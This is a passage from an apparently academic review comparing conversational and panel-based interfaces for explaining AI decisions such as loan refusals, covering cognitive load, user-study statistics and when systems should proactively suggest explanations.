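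The statistics are fragile too. The chat's mean rating for understanding was 4.07, against 3.69 for the other interface, a total difference of five points across 13 people. The strongest result would come from five people rating the chat one point higher and everyone else rating the two equally. Even then, an exact two-sided version of the team's test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, gives p = 0.06. Getting a value below 0.05 requires a one-sided test or an approximation meant for larger samples.

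The p-value of 0.001 for knowing how to inquire is harder to explain. The ratings differ by six points in total, and the smallest exact p-value for a gap of that size is 0.03. No common version of the test gives a value near 0.001. The same figure also appears beside the ratings for control, which have 0.014 elsewhere, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. The team also tested each rating separately, which makes it more likely that at least one difference is due to chance.

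People may have preferred the chat partly for its novelty. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that differed only in looks and in being labelled "old" or "new". Up to 77 per cent preferred the "new" one, and people rated their preferred chatbot up to 11.6 per cent higher than the other. In the ConvXAI study, 69 per cent preferred the chat and rated it 10 per cent higher for understanding. Novelty alone could produce differences of that size, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 28 per cent gap on whether people had enough explanations.

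Participants may also want to please the researchers. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) describes 450 interviews in Bangalore, in which people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. Shen and colleagues built both interfaces, but participants could probably guess which one was the invention and which was the baseline.

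The result may not apply to people who know less about the task. The participants came from university mailing lists, and all of them had written research papers or drafts. They knew what an abstract is supposed to do and could tell when a comment on one was silly. Loan applicants often lack this kind of knowledge. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that most papers drew conclusions about people beyond the population they had studied. The ConvXAI paper does this when its summary calls the chat more useful "for humans".

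### Replacing the templates

Later systems have dropped the fixed list of questions that limited this chat. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, describe EMCEE, which answers free-form questions about an explanation the user has already seen. In their test with 60 people, those who talked to EMCEE improved their understanding of the explanations more than those who read about them on their own.

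Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the conversational part of a system matters. They kept TalkToModel's data, prediction model and explanation methods, but replaced its parser and templates with a small language model that calls explanation functions. Thirty lay users worked with both versions. With the new version, they answered 92.1 per cent of questions about the prediction model correctly, compared with 59.0 per cent with the old one, and needed about half as many turns per correct answer.

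The two chats differed by 33 points even though the explanations behind them were identical. A rebuilt ConvXAI might therefore do better against the panel than the original did, but the SimXAI result doesn't establish this, because nobody in that experiment used a panel. In separate tests, between 6 and 9 per cent of the language model's replies were not fully faithful to what the explanation function had returned.

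### The steeper learning curve

Participants, especially those who knew less about AI, found the chat harder to learn than the panel. Shen and colleagues list this among the limitations, but it is the most relevant finding for non-experts. Participants had to work out what answers to expect from the chat, whereas the panel displayed all its answers. One participant who preferred the chat still said that the panel was easier to use.

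This seems to conflict with the chat's higher rating on knowing how to ask about a sentence, but both can be true. The chat's suggestions help with the next step on a particular comment, but they don't show everything that is available. The average rating also combines people who knew a lot about AI with people who knew little, and the second group reported the difficulty most.

People also differed in what they wanted from an answer. Those who knew AI well asked how the developers had built and trained the model, while others wanted to know who had released it and whether it was reliable. One participant with no AI background didn't understand what "prediction confidence" meant. Long conversations also caused trouble because earlier answers scrolled out of sight. One person proposed a separate session for each sentence.

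Shen and colleagues recommend telling users at the start what the system can answer, and they expect the extra effort to disappear with practice. The drop in tutorial requests is consistent with that expectation, but it comes from people who had watched a demonstration and returned for a second session. Someone who wants to know why a bank refused them a loan will probably use the interface once, with no demonstration.

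## Mental effort when explanations arrive all at once or step by step

A loan refusal can be hard to understand because the model's reasoning is complicated, or because the interface makes simple reasoning hard to find. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in the 1980s, separates these two sources of effort. In *The Keyhole Effect*, Reddy (2026) attributes *intrinsic load* to the task and *extraneous load* to poor interface design. The theory also includes *germane load*, the effort that goes into learning.

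The loan case involves all three kinds of cognitive load. Understanding that the missing credit history counted for more than the size of the loan is intrinsic load, which no interface can remove without leaving something out. Searching through ten charts for the one that shows what to change is extraneous load. Working out what that chart implies for the next application is germane load. A designer wants to reduce extraneous load and keep germane load, but it is difficult to check whether a design does this because both feel like effort to the applicant.

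### What step-by-step delivery saves and costs

Progressive disclosure, which presents explanations step by step, is meant to reduce extraneous cognitive load. People can keep only about four items in working memory while busy with a task. When every explanation appears at once, a user faces many more than that and has to decide which to ignore before understanding any of them.

Users of the SelectXAI panel complained about explanations that arrive all at once, as did people interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025). One AI expert described "30 plots slapped down" in front of the user. Two users preferred guidance to seeing everything at once, and one often read only the first sentence of a long text. The paper recommends a short first layer that users can scan quickly and expand if they want more, particularly when they are tired or short of time.

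A conversation also starts with little on the screen, but it adds four costs of its own:

- *Wording a question.* The applicant has to turn a vague worry into a request, which takes more thought than recognising a suitable label.
- *Waiting.* A pause takes little effort in itself, but it can interrupt a train of thought.
- *Remembering earlier answers.* By the fourth turn, the attribution from the first may have left the screen, and the applicant needs it to make sense of the latest reply.
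- *Scrolling back.* Anyone who has forgotten the attribution must find it among the other messages, then return to the current answer and compare the two from memory.

Panels avoid the first kind of effort and usually the second. They don't always avoid the third, because tabs that show one explanation at a time hide the previous one, though the applicant knows where to find it again.

The content of an explanation affects load too. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), counterfactual explanations reduced reported load when the AI's prediction was correct. People also reported less load when the AI was more confident. If a chat offers more counterfactuals than the panel it is compared with, some of the difference in load may come from the counterfactuals rather than the conversation.

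### Starting simple in an emotion meter

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, tested how much detail people want in a program's explanations. Their program, the E-meter, rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is by adding up the emotional weights of individual words. It uses the 600 words that best predicted mood in earlier diary entries, and its ratings are off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

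One version showed a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word green, orange or red as the user typed, so people could see which words were moving the gauge. A hundred people tried both, half starting with each. They expected the version with coloured words to perform better, but no longer thought so after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and undermined the rules of thumb they had formed about the program. For example, someone who writes "not a terrible day" might see "terrible" turn red and start to doubt a gauge that had seemed about right.

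After a second study, Springer and Whittaker proposed that a system should begin with simplified feedback, which helps people form a working idea of how it operates, and give more detail later. They acknowledged that the simplified feedback hides potential errors. This is a drawback for a loan applicant, because an odd attribution may be the only sign that the model has made a mistake. The applicant may need that detail to object to the decision, even if it makes the explanation harder to follow.

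The coloured words appeared automatically in that version. The study therefore supports showing less information at first, but it gives no reason to prefer a chat to a panel with collapsible sections.

### A reading-cost example

Suppose, for illustration, that a panel holds ten explanations and each takes 20 seconds to read, so reading all of them takes 200 seconds. In a conversation, the user spends 15 seconds wording each question, 5 waiting and 20 reading the answer, or 40 seconds in total. Five questions also take 200 seconds, so the conversation is faster than reading the whole panel for users who ask fewer than five questions and slower for those who ask more.

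But few people read a whole panel if they can tell which parts they need. Suppose the applicant scans the ten labels at 2 seconds each and reads only the useful explanations. If three are useful, scanning takes 20 seconds and reading takes 60, for a total of 80 seconds, compared with 120 in the conversation.

| Explanations needed | Panel, reading everything | Panel, choosing by label | Conversation |
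|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| 3 | 200 s | 80 s | 120 s |
| 5 | 200 s | 120 s | 200 s |
| 10 | 200 s | 220 s | 400 s |

With these numbers, a panel user who can choose by label is as fast as a conversation user for one explanation and faster for two or more. Scanning takes 20 seconds once, while wording a question and waiting for the answer together take 20 seconds for every question.

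The panel's advantage depends on whether users can skip explanations they do not need. If the applicant needs three explanations but opens five to find them, the panel takes 120 seconds, the same as the conversation, and if they open six, it is slower. The applicant is quite likely to guess wrong twice when the labels are "SHAP", "MACE" and "partial dependence", but much less likely to when one of them is "What would have to change?" Much of the case for conversation may therefore depend on panels being badly labelled. Conversations can also take longer, since each question the system misreads adds another 40 seconds.

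Time is only a rough measure of mental effort. The 5 seconds of waiting may take almost no mental effort, while the 15 seconds of wording may be the hardest part. Researchers usually compare effort by asking people how demanding the task was.

### What a NASA-TLX score can show

NASA-TLX, the usual questionnaire for measuring mental effort, comes from aviation research. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In the original procedure, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose which mattered more, and these choices determine how much each scale counts toward the overall score. Many researchers now skip this step and use the unweighted average of the six ratings, called the raw TLX, which runs from 0 to 100.

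The score is useful for comparing how demanding people found two interfaces for the same task, but it doesn't distinguish between intrinsic, extraneous and germane load. One applicant might struggle to find the counterfactual, while another finds it immediately but struggles to understand it. Both could score 50, although a better interface would solve only the first applicant's problem.

An overall workload score can also hide changes in its parts. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment on Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by testing a few at a time. When explanations were given as rules, average mental demand fell from 64.1 to 59.4 and frustration from 49.5 to 40.4. Across all formats, explanations did not significantly increase the overall score, but that result alone does not show these reductions. The performance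 ratings need particular care because a high rating means failure on the standard form, whereas in this study a rise from 33.8 to 53.1 counted as an improvement.

A low effort score is also ambiguous. People may report little effort because the interface made checking easy, or because they accepted the first answer and checked nothing. Researchers need to interpret the scores together with accuracy, and ideally with a record of what people looked at.

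### Opposite results for chat

Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres (2022), in *User interactions with chatbot interfaces vs. Menu-based interfaces*, compared the two interfaces in a customer service experiment. People had a higher cognitive load and felt less autonomy, or control over what they were doing, with the chatbot than with the menus. Both effects made them less satisfied.

Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, found lower load with a chat. They recruited 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries and gave each one either a dashboard or a chat that ran on GPT-4o. Both gave access to the same invented year of factory data. The managers did three tasks in a fixed order and completed NASA-TLX after each:

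1. Find the day in May when the factory consumed the most.
2. Choose the cutting machine that would benefit most from switching itself off when idle, and a second choice.
3. Assign three specialist crews to three machines from different families, using 16 pieces of information.

The team scored each task's complexity in advance by counting the pieces of information each step required and adding two points for every link between steps. The team grouped its scores into 5-point bands, and the workload figures below are approximate conversions from those bands.

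| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Workload, chat | 14 | 23 | 40 |
| Workload, dashboard | 34 | 34 | 51 |
| Time, chat | 81 s | 209 s | 380 s |
| Time, dashboard | 118 s | 181 s | 339 s |
| Accuracy, chat | 93% | 87% | 47% |
| Accuracy, dashboard | 86% | 83% | 50% |

The chat's workload advantage fell from about 20 points in the first task to about 11 in the other two. Figliè and colleagues' analysis still shows a reliable difference in the hardest task, although they write in their discussion that the advantage disappeared. The chat was clearly faster and more accurate only in the first task. Its accuracy over all three was 75.6 per cent against 73.0, a gap that could easily be chance. The accuracy figures for the harder tasks also depend on the team's scoring formula, and a manager could reasonably have weighed the factors differently.

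People found the chat easier but didn't do noticeably better work. Lower mental load is still a benefit, though these results give little evidence that it leads to better decisions.

### Why the results may differ

Figliè and colleagues suggest that the results conflict because language models have improved. The experiment by Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres came out before ChatGPT, and people often had to rephrase requests until an older chatbot recognized one. This explanation is plausible and fits the SimXAI experiment, in which replacing an older parser with a language model halved the number of turns per correct answer. But nobody has compared the mental load of an old and a new chatbot with that of the same menu, so we can only guess how much of the conflict this explains.

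Each chat was also compared with a different interface, which may matter just as much. A customer-service menu shows people their options in words, and choosing one may complete the job. A factory dashboard shows charts, which people have to find, read and combine. The same chatbot could easily be harder to use than the menu and easier than the dashboard. An explanation panel resembles both, since people choose from labels and then often have to read a chart.

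The fixed order of tasks explains the shrinking advantage better than it explains the conflict itself. Workload on the dashboard was about 34 in both of the first two tasks, although the second was three times as complex by the team's measure. People were probably still learning the dashboard during the first task, despite a tutorial, and needed less effort for this as the work got harder. If so, practice with the dashboard narrowed the gap, and complexity may have had little effect on it. The team kept the order fixed because each task built on the one before, and they acknowledge that this confounds complexity with position. The first task may be the most relevant of the three for someone who will use an explanation interface only once.

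The experiment also removed much of the effort of wording a question. The first task was already worded as a question that a chat can answer: "On which day in May did the factory consume the most?" Of the 64 people who used the chat, 29 pasted in at least part of a task. They finished about 59 seconds faster on average than the others but reported no less workload. A loan applicant has no such text to paste and has to word the question themselves. The 15 seconds in the reading-time example represent this step.

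The participants used these interfaces for customer service and data lookup, not to understand a model. They could stop once their request was fulfilled or they had found the fact they needed. Someone who asks why a model refused a loan may need to follow the answer, question it and compare it with another. The results are therefore good evidence of how much effort it takes to get information from an interface, but only indirect evidence of how much it takes to understand an explanation.

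### Twenty people who tried both

*Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that the same team ran before the main one. Twenty people, 18 of them from computer science, used a chat for two tasks and a commercial factory dashboard for two others. Workload was lower with the chat in all four tasks, but the difference was statistically clear only in the first. Each comparison involved ten people per interface.

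In the interviews, people described using the dashboard as finding the right view, remembering a number, switching to another view and comparing. One zoomed in on a machine and could not work out how to get back. Another participant called the chat "one shot", because you ask and it answers. But people still had to phrase the request clearly and check answers that looked doubtful, and some asked the same question again to see whether the answer changed. All 18 who expressed a preference would choose the dashboard when they needed to be confident, and 15 of 18 would choose the chat when speed mattered.

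One task in the small study, about machines left idle, was nearly the same as the second task in the main experiment. People took about 46 per cent less time with the chat than with the dashboard in the small study, but about 15 per cent longer in the main one, though that second difference could be chance. The small groups may explain the conflicting results, but the dashboards also differed. The first was a full commercial product, while the team built the second for the experiment and included only the data and views that the tasks required. A dashboard with less irrelevant material ought to be easier to use, so how chat compares with a dashboard may depend heavily on how much the designers left out.

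### Does knowing more about data help?

Figliè and colleagues expected the chat to help people who rarely work with data the most, because dashboards should be hardest for them. But data literacy, measured with a 12-item questionnaire, had no reliable effect on the differences in workload or time between the interfaces. Managers in the group with the lowest data literacy were about 12 percentage points more accurate with the chat than with the dashboard, while the other groups showed no clear difference. However, the planned comparison between the highest and lowest groups was not significant.

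This is weak evidence that data literacy doesn't matter. The managers rated their own skills, which people often judge poorly. Their jobs also involved operational decisions, so even the lowest group may have been used to charts. The team suggests directly testing people's ability to read charts, which would better predict whether they can use a dashboard. For explanation interfaces, we still need a comparison with people who have never had to read a dashboard.

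### When the chat does the guiding

Another comparison favours conversation more strongly. In *From Clicks to Conversations*, Wen, Kochhar and colleagues (2025) gave 51 people ten statistical tasks in each of five programs. These were four established packages with graphical interfaces (JMP, SAS, SPSS and Stata) and StatZ, the team's own conversational agent. People got 80 per cent of the tasks right with StatZ, 46 per cent with Stata and about 30 per cent with each of the other three.

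Participants took an average of 954 seconds with StatZ and between 1,172 and 1,270 seconds with the four older packages. They were supposed to stop after 20 minutes (1,200 seconds), but the averages for three of the older packages are over that limit. Many participants must have run out of time with the older packages, which would also have lowered their accuracy.

StatZ is closer to guided chat than to free-text chat. It covers 42 methods, explains each step, and lets people select from a short list, such as four ways of rescaling a column of numbers. Wen and colleagues attribute its success partly to the guidance and partly to the limited choice. A small menu program with the same explanations might have done nearly as well against four professional packages, each with far more functions than the tasks required.

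Wen and colleagues conclude that StatZ reduces cognitive load, based on measures such as speed, keystrokes and people's comments rather than a questionnaire about cognitive load. The conclusion is reasonable for beginners who had no idea which statistical test to use. One participant with very little statistical background liked having everything explained, while another complained that the homepage had too many words. Guidance that saves beginners from searching can be extra reading for people who already know what to do.

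### When the transcript gets long

Reddy makes the most developed case against chat, arguing that a conversation is like looking at a large room through a keyhole. The phrase comes from 1984 work on control-room displays, which showed operators only a small part of the information at once. Each new chat reply pushes the earlier ones up the screen, so users can't learn to find information in a fixed place. Conditions set many messages ago may still apply without being visible. A loan officer might lower the loan to 100,000, ask several other questions, and forget that the later scores are all based on the smaller loan.

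*The Keyhole Effect* is an argument and not an experiment. Reddy builds it from research on memory and perception and puts its central claim into a formula:

O = max(0, m − v − W)

Here m is the number of items a person needs in order to reason correctly, v is how many of them are visible, W is the capacity of working memory, which Reddy sets at about four, and O is the overload. If a task needs eight items, a chat that shows one produces an overload of 8 − 1 − 4 = 3, while a dashboard that shows seven produces none. Reddy labels these values illustrative and proposes experiments to test whether chat causes more load and more errors from forgotten conditions.

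The mental effort a chat requires depends largely on whether it shows only one item at a time. A single reply can contain a table, and most windows have room for more than one reply. Suppose a loan officer wants to compare the original score of 0.19 with 0.22 for a higher income, 0.27 for a smaller loan and 0.30 for both. The comparison is awkward if the scores are in four separate messages, but a system could put all four in one reply. However, the officer would have to ask for the table, or the designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

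The factory experiment also fits the formula poorly. Its hardest task required 16 pieces of information. With one visible, the overload is 11 by the formula, so a dashboard showing even half of them should have a large advantage. Yet managers reported less workload with the chat and were about as accurate. Presumably the chat did some of the comparing, so they didn't have to keep all 16 in mind. If so, m depends on how much of the work the system takes over, as well as on the task.

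Reddy makes a similar allowance for StatZ, which spares novices from remembering which statistical test suits which data. He limits the argument mainly to open-ended exploration, where people compare several possible answers and keep changing direction. He also cites the customer-service experiment as support and attributes its result to uncertainty about how to phrase a request. That may be right, but Nguyen, Sidorova and Torres modelled autonomy, competence, load and satisfaction, not uncertainty.

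There is some direct evidence that people want an overview when results appear one at a time. *Engagement and Usability of Conversational Search* (Fergencs and Meier, 2021) describes a study in which ten people searched a medical website with its ordinary search page and with a chatbot that predated modern language models. Almost everyone complained that the chatbot's small window showed only one result at a time. People also disliked waiting two or three seconds for a reply. With the chatbot, they took about two minutes longer per task and sent about one and a half times as many queries, though neither difference was statistically significant with so few people. Nine of the ten said they would rather use the search page.

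Those complaints concern the cramped window as much as conversation, and a larger window would have fixed some of them. But long explanation chats can have the same problem in a full-sized window, as ConvXAI users found when earlier answers scrolled out of sight. The problem may even be worse for explanations than for factory data. A chat can compare 16 figures and report the best machine, which may be all the manager needs. An applicant judging whether a refusal was reasonable has to weigh the reasons personally, so the system can do less of the comparing and the applicant needs to see more of the earlier answers at once.

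## When the system should suggest an explanation

In the reading-time example, wording a question took 15 seconds, almost as long as reading the answer. A *suggestion* is a next question or explanation that the system proposes unasked, so the user can click on it instead of wording a question. But users also have to read the suggestions they don't want, and a long list can be as tiring as a screen full of charts. Designers of a mixed-initiative system therefore have to decide whether it should suggest anything, what it should suggest, how many options it should show and how it should return control to the user.

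### How explanation dialogues go

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, US Supreme Court hearings, Reddit question threads and chatbot transcripts. They labelled each move and turned the recurring sequences into a protocol, a set of rules for which move can follow which:

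1. Someone opens the dialogue with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer can go first.
2. After a question, the explainer either answers or asks for clarification.
3. After an explanation, the questioner acknowledges it, asks a follow-up question or disputes it.
4. A follow-up question leads to further explanation of the same topic, and this can repeat.
5. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation. The other side accepts the point, counters it or explains further.
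6. The dialogue ends or returns to the explanation. A question about a new topic starts a new dialogue.

A refused applicant might dispute the attribution by replying, "But I do have a credit history, with a bank abroad." A list of suggested questions gives the applicant no way to say this. Except in the Reddit threads, the dialogues most often ended with an explanation, so silence after one is normal and doesn't necessarily call for a prompt.

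Madumal and colleagues tested the protocol with 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. Software predicted the opponent's plans, partly from where the opponent was looking, and a hidden person worded the predictions as chat messages. In one dialogue, the agent opened by predicting a route to Kansas City. The player asked about Pittsburgh, got an answer, then objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent agreed and revised its prediction.

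Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The hidden person was deliberately following it, so only the players' side of each dialogue tested it. A good fit also doesn't mean that the protocol helps anyone understand. The protocol allows the explainer to speak first but doesn't specify when that is a good idea.

### Weighing a suggestion's costs and benefits

Horvitz (1999) gives a rule for this decision in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. His program, LookOut, read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask whether they wanted to schedule one, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

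Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. There are four possible outcomes, because the system either acts (A) or doesn't (¬A), and the user either has the goal (G) or doesn't (¬G). If u is the value of each outcome, the expected values are

acting: p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

not acting: p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

Let B be the benefit of wanted help, u(A,G) − u(¬A,G), and C the cost of unwanted help, u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G). Acting is better when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when p exceeds

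p* = C / (C + B)

Suppose an applicant has just read the attribution, and the system could suggest a counterfactual in a pop-up window. If an unwanted pop-up does 1 unit of harm and a wanted one does 4 units of good, the pop-up helps on average only when the probability that the applicant wants it is above 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. An unobtrusive button below the attribution might do only 0.25 units of harm when unwanted, which lowers the threshold to 0.25 / 4.25, or about 0.06. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the applicant wants the counterfactual, the pop-up does harm on average (0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.5), while the button does good (0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.175).

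The main argument for quiet suggestions is that a system usually has only a rough idea of what a user wants, and a button offering an explanation is worth showing even if the user wants it just one time in seventeen.

People may miss a quiet suggestion. If half of those who want the counterfactual overlook the button, the button's benefit falls to 2 and its threshold rises to 0.11. The pop-up is then the better choice when p is above about 0.27. A pop-up might be justified if the applicant is about to reapply for 100,000 because they believe a smaller loan will be approved.

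Horvitz gets a similar pair of thresholds by letting the system ask before acting. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is less useful than a wanted one, so it is best when the probability that the user wants the action is intermediate. LookOut also had a quieter mode, which put a red check mark on its icon when it would otherwise have acted. Users could hover over the icon to see what it proposed.

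Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task and less disruptive when the screen has free space. The paper doesn't test whether LookOut left people better off, and its default values are a designer's judgement. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold as the situation changes than for setting its exact value.

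### Acceptance and interruption in programming tools

Programming assistants often offer unrequested help, so they are useful for measuring how people respond to it. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) logged 229 offers to improve professional developers' code over five days. Developers took up 52 per cent of the offers that appeared just after they committed, or saved, a finished piece of work. They took up 31 per cent of those that appeared after they turned down one of the assistant's edits, and dismissed 62 per cent. One developer said an offer felt "like advertisement".

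The fallback explanations that Moore and Paris called for should be available when a user has just rejected an explanation, but the user may not want the system to push another one.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code when the assistant started the chat and 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions fit better with what people are thinking. But people probably start a chat when they have a harder problem, which could also explain the gap.

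Even a delay of about a second can matter. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, tested three timing policies, one after another, with nine developers:

| Timing | Suggestions shown | Accepted | Rejected within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every keystroke | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| After a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| After a pause adjusted to recent acceptance | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

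Most of the improvement came from waiting for a pause, and the adaptive method added little. Some of the improvement may also reflect practice, since everyone went through the policies in the same order. A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean the system helped more, because a system can raise the rate by showing fewer suggestions.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reports similar findings from two earlier studies. In a two-week study, 18 people accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they considered appropriate, though they may have called a moment appropriate because they wanted the suggestion. In the other study, help at natural pauses made 24 developers 17 per cent more efficient, but when suggestions came too often, developers began waiting for the AI instead of trying to solve problems themselves.

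*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes after an on-screen interruption during a bug fix. If an unwanted suggestion wastes 10 minutes and a wanted one saves 5, the system should make a suggestion only when the probability that the user wants it is above 10 / 15, or 0.67, so it should nearly always stay quiet. The same paper cites a 65-participant study that found a preference rate of 90 per cent for an assistant that responded to the user's state and 47 per cent for one that was always present.

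A person reading about a refused loan loses less from an interruption than a programmer does. If an unwanted suggestion takes 5 seconds to read and a wanted one saves the 15 seconds needed to word a question, the system should make a suggestion when the probability that it is wanted exceeds 0.25. The benefit is greater for someone who would never have thought of the question. Results from programming therefore probably overstate the harm of interrupting an applicant. Their advice about timing still seems sound, so the suggestion should go below the explanation, where people reach it when they finish reading.

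### Choosing what to suggest

| Policy | What the applicant sees after an attribution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The same questions in the same order as before | People may choose the top items because of their position |
| Random order | The available questions, shuffled | The most useful question may come last |
| Rule tied to the last explanation | "What would have to change?" | Not everyone has the same next question |
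| Model of the user | A choice based on what the applicant seems to understand | The system needs many turns to learn about the applicant |

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, used a fixed list in a guided chat, partly so that the system couldn't misread a typed question. With a fixed list, researchers can't easily tell whether people chose an option because they wanted it or because it was at the top. The loan chat by He and colleagues also showed its options in a fixed order, which they acknowledge may have biased people's choices. Shuffling the list averages out position effects across users, but it makes a button harder for any one user to find again.

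The system can follow a rule of suggesting an explanation that covers what the previous one left out. An attribution doesn't show an applicant what to change, so a counterfactual is a natural next step. If the counterfactual requires a credit history they can't build soon, a what-if question lets them try a change they can make. ConvXAI's prompts followed a similar rule.

There is little evidence that suggesting an explanation changes which explanations people look at. A study by He and colleagues compared a basic guided chat with a version that added adaptive steering and freer conversation, and found no significant difference in how often people used any of the five explanation methods. The comparison counted total use, so it could have missed a change in the order in which people viewed them.

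The most ambitious policy tracks what the user already knows. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) calls an explanation co-constructive when the explainer keeps monitoring the other person's understanding and adjusts its support. Robrecht and Kopp (2023) built such an explainer in *SNAPE*. *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes an extended version, SNAPE-PM, which teaches people the board game Quarto.

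SNAPE-PM stores the rules as a network of facts, with an estimate of how well the user understands each one. It also estimates four things about the user from their behaviour:

- *Expertise* rises with positive feedback, which users give by clicking a smiley.
- *Cognitive load* rises when they type more slowly or delete more than they usually do.
- *Attentiveness* depends on how often they give feedback.
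- *Cooperativeness* depends on how often they type questions.

After each turn, the program updates these estimates and searches for the move that should add most to the user's understanding. It can introduce a fact, answer a question, or return to an earlier fact by rephrasing it, adding detail, or giving an example or comparison. An experienced player might get a comparison with chess, which could confuse a beginner.

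In an experiment with 199 people, one group used the full system and another used a version that tracked only their knowledge. A third group received each fact once and couldn't respond. People who used the full system understood the game significantly better than the third group. The knowledge-only group's scores fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group's, so the result is weak evidence that tracking anything beyond knowledge helps.

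The adaptive explanations also took about 146 turns, compared with 80 for the fixed explanation. People who got more explanation and could ask questions ought to have learned more, even if the system had not tailored what came next. A fairer comparison would give another group the same number of turns in a fixed order. Participants rated the fixed explanation as more consistent, and Mindlin and colleagues cite other research in which adaptive explanations did not reliably do better.

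The main obstacle to modeling a loan applicant is the short conversation, because three questions give a system very little from which to estimate expertise or cognitive load. For a conversation that short, it is probably enough for the system to remember which explanations the applicant has opened and use a simple rule to suggest the next one. A detailed user model makes more sense for a loan officer who uses the system every day.

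### How many options to show

The threshold rule is applied to each suggestion separately. Ten buttons that each have a 10 per cent chance of being useful would all pass the 0.06 threshold, but showing them all would recreate the crowded screen that overwhelmed people in the ConvXAI prototype. Each extra button makes the others slower to read, so adding one does more harm when there are already many on the screen.

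Offering too few options can also be a problem because it makes the conversation longer. *Conversational Browsing* (Vakulenko, Savenkov and de Rijke, 2020) studied a chat system that helps people explore a catalogue of more than 2,000 public datasets. The system lists properties such as topic or region, and the user picks one, skips the list or rules something out, so nobody has to start with a query. In simulations, finding a dataset took an average of 18 turns with three options per message, 11 with six and 9 with eight. The team chose six to balance shorter conversations against the limits of working memory.

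In one experiment, 24 students looked for datasets whose titles used different words from the task descriptions. They succeeded in 16 of 24 attempts by browsing and in 5 of 24 with a chat that required a query. The mismatch in wording favoured browsing, but non-experts face the same kind of mismatch when a system uses the term "counterfactual" and they would ask "what should I do differently?"

Even so, 70 per cent preferred the query chat. Vakulenko and colleagues suggest that people were used to search engines and didn't know how often their answers were wrong. So removing suggestions because users say they would rather type could make the system worse for them.

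An explanation system has perhaps ten items to offer instead of 2,000, so showing only a few at a time is less of a drawback. With three options per list and a "more" button, the user reaches the last explanation on the fourth list. Three unobtrusive buttons seem a reasonable starting point, though none of these studies tested that number for explanations.

### Handing control back

If LookOut asked a question and got no reply, it waited for a while, then withdrew. It waited longer when it calculated a higher probability that the user wanted help, and it treated closing the email as a refusal. When it couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish scheduling. An explanation system can similarly offer "Try a different loan amount" with an empty box, instead of guessing which amount the applicant has in mind.

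In interviews before their main study, Kuo and colleagues found that developers often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks rather than because they disagreed. The developers also found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself, and preferred a small cue that they could expand. A dismissed suggestion may still be useful later, so it should disappear from view but remain available in a menu.

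Users also need to be able to change the subject. SNAPE-PM pauses when someone starts typing, but it sometimes interpreted a question correctly but explained something else first. This happened when the answer was complex and depended on facts the user hadn't yet learned. A human teacher might do the same, but would normally say so. An applicant who asks why income counted and gets a paragraph about credit history could easily conclude that the bank is avoiding the question. It would be better to answer briefly and offer the background as a suggestion.

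### Steering people away from awkward questions

The bank chooses which questions to suggest, and it may sometimes use that choice to avoid a difficult one. It may prefer "How can I improve my chances?" to "How often is the model wrong about people like me?" because the first treats the refusal as the applicant's problem, while the second could lead to a complaint. An applicant who only clicks on suggestions might never think to ask the second.

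The threshold rule can produce this result even if nobody decides to hide anything. Suppose the question about errors is worth 4 to an applicant who wants it, but the bank subtracts 3.5 for the complaints it expects. The benefit in the formula falls to 0.5, which raises the threshold for showing a quiet button from 0.06 to 0.33. The question then disappears for most applicants. A system that learns from clicks can entrench the omission, because it gets no clicks on questions it doesn't show.

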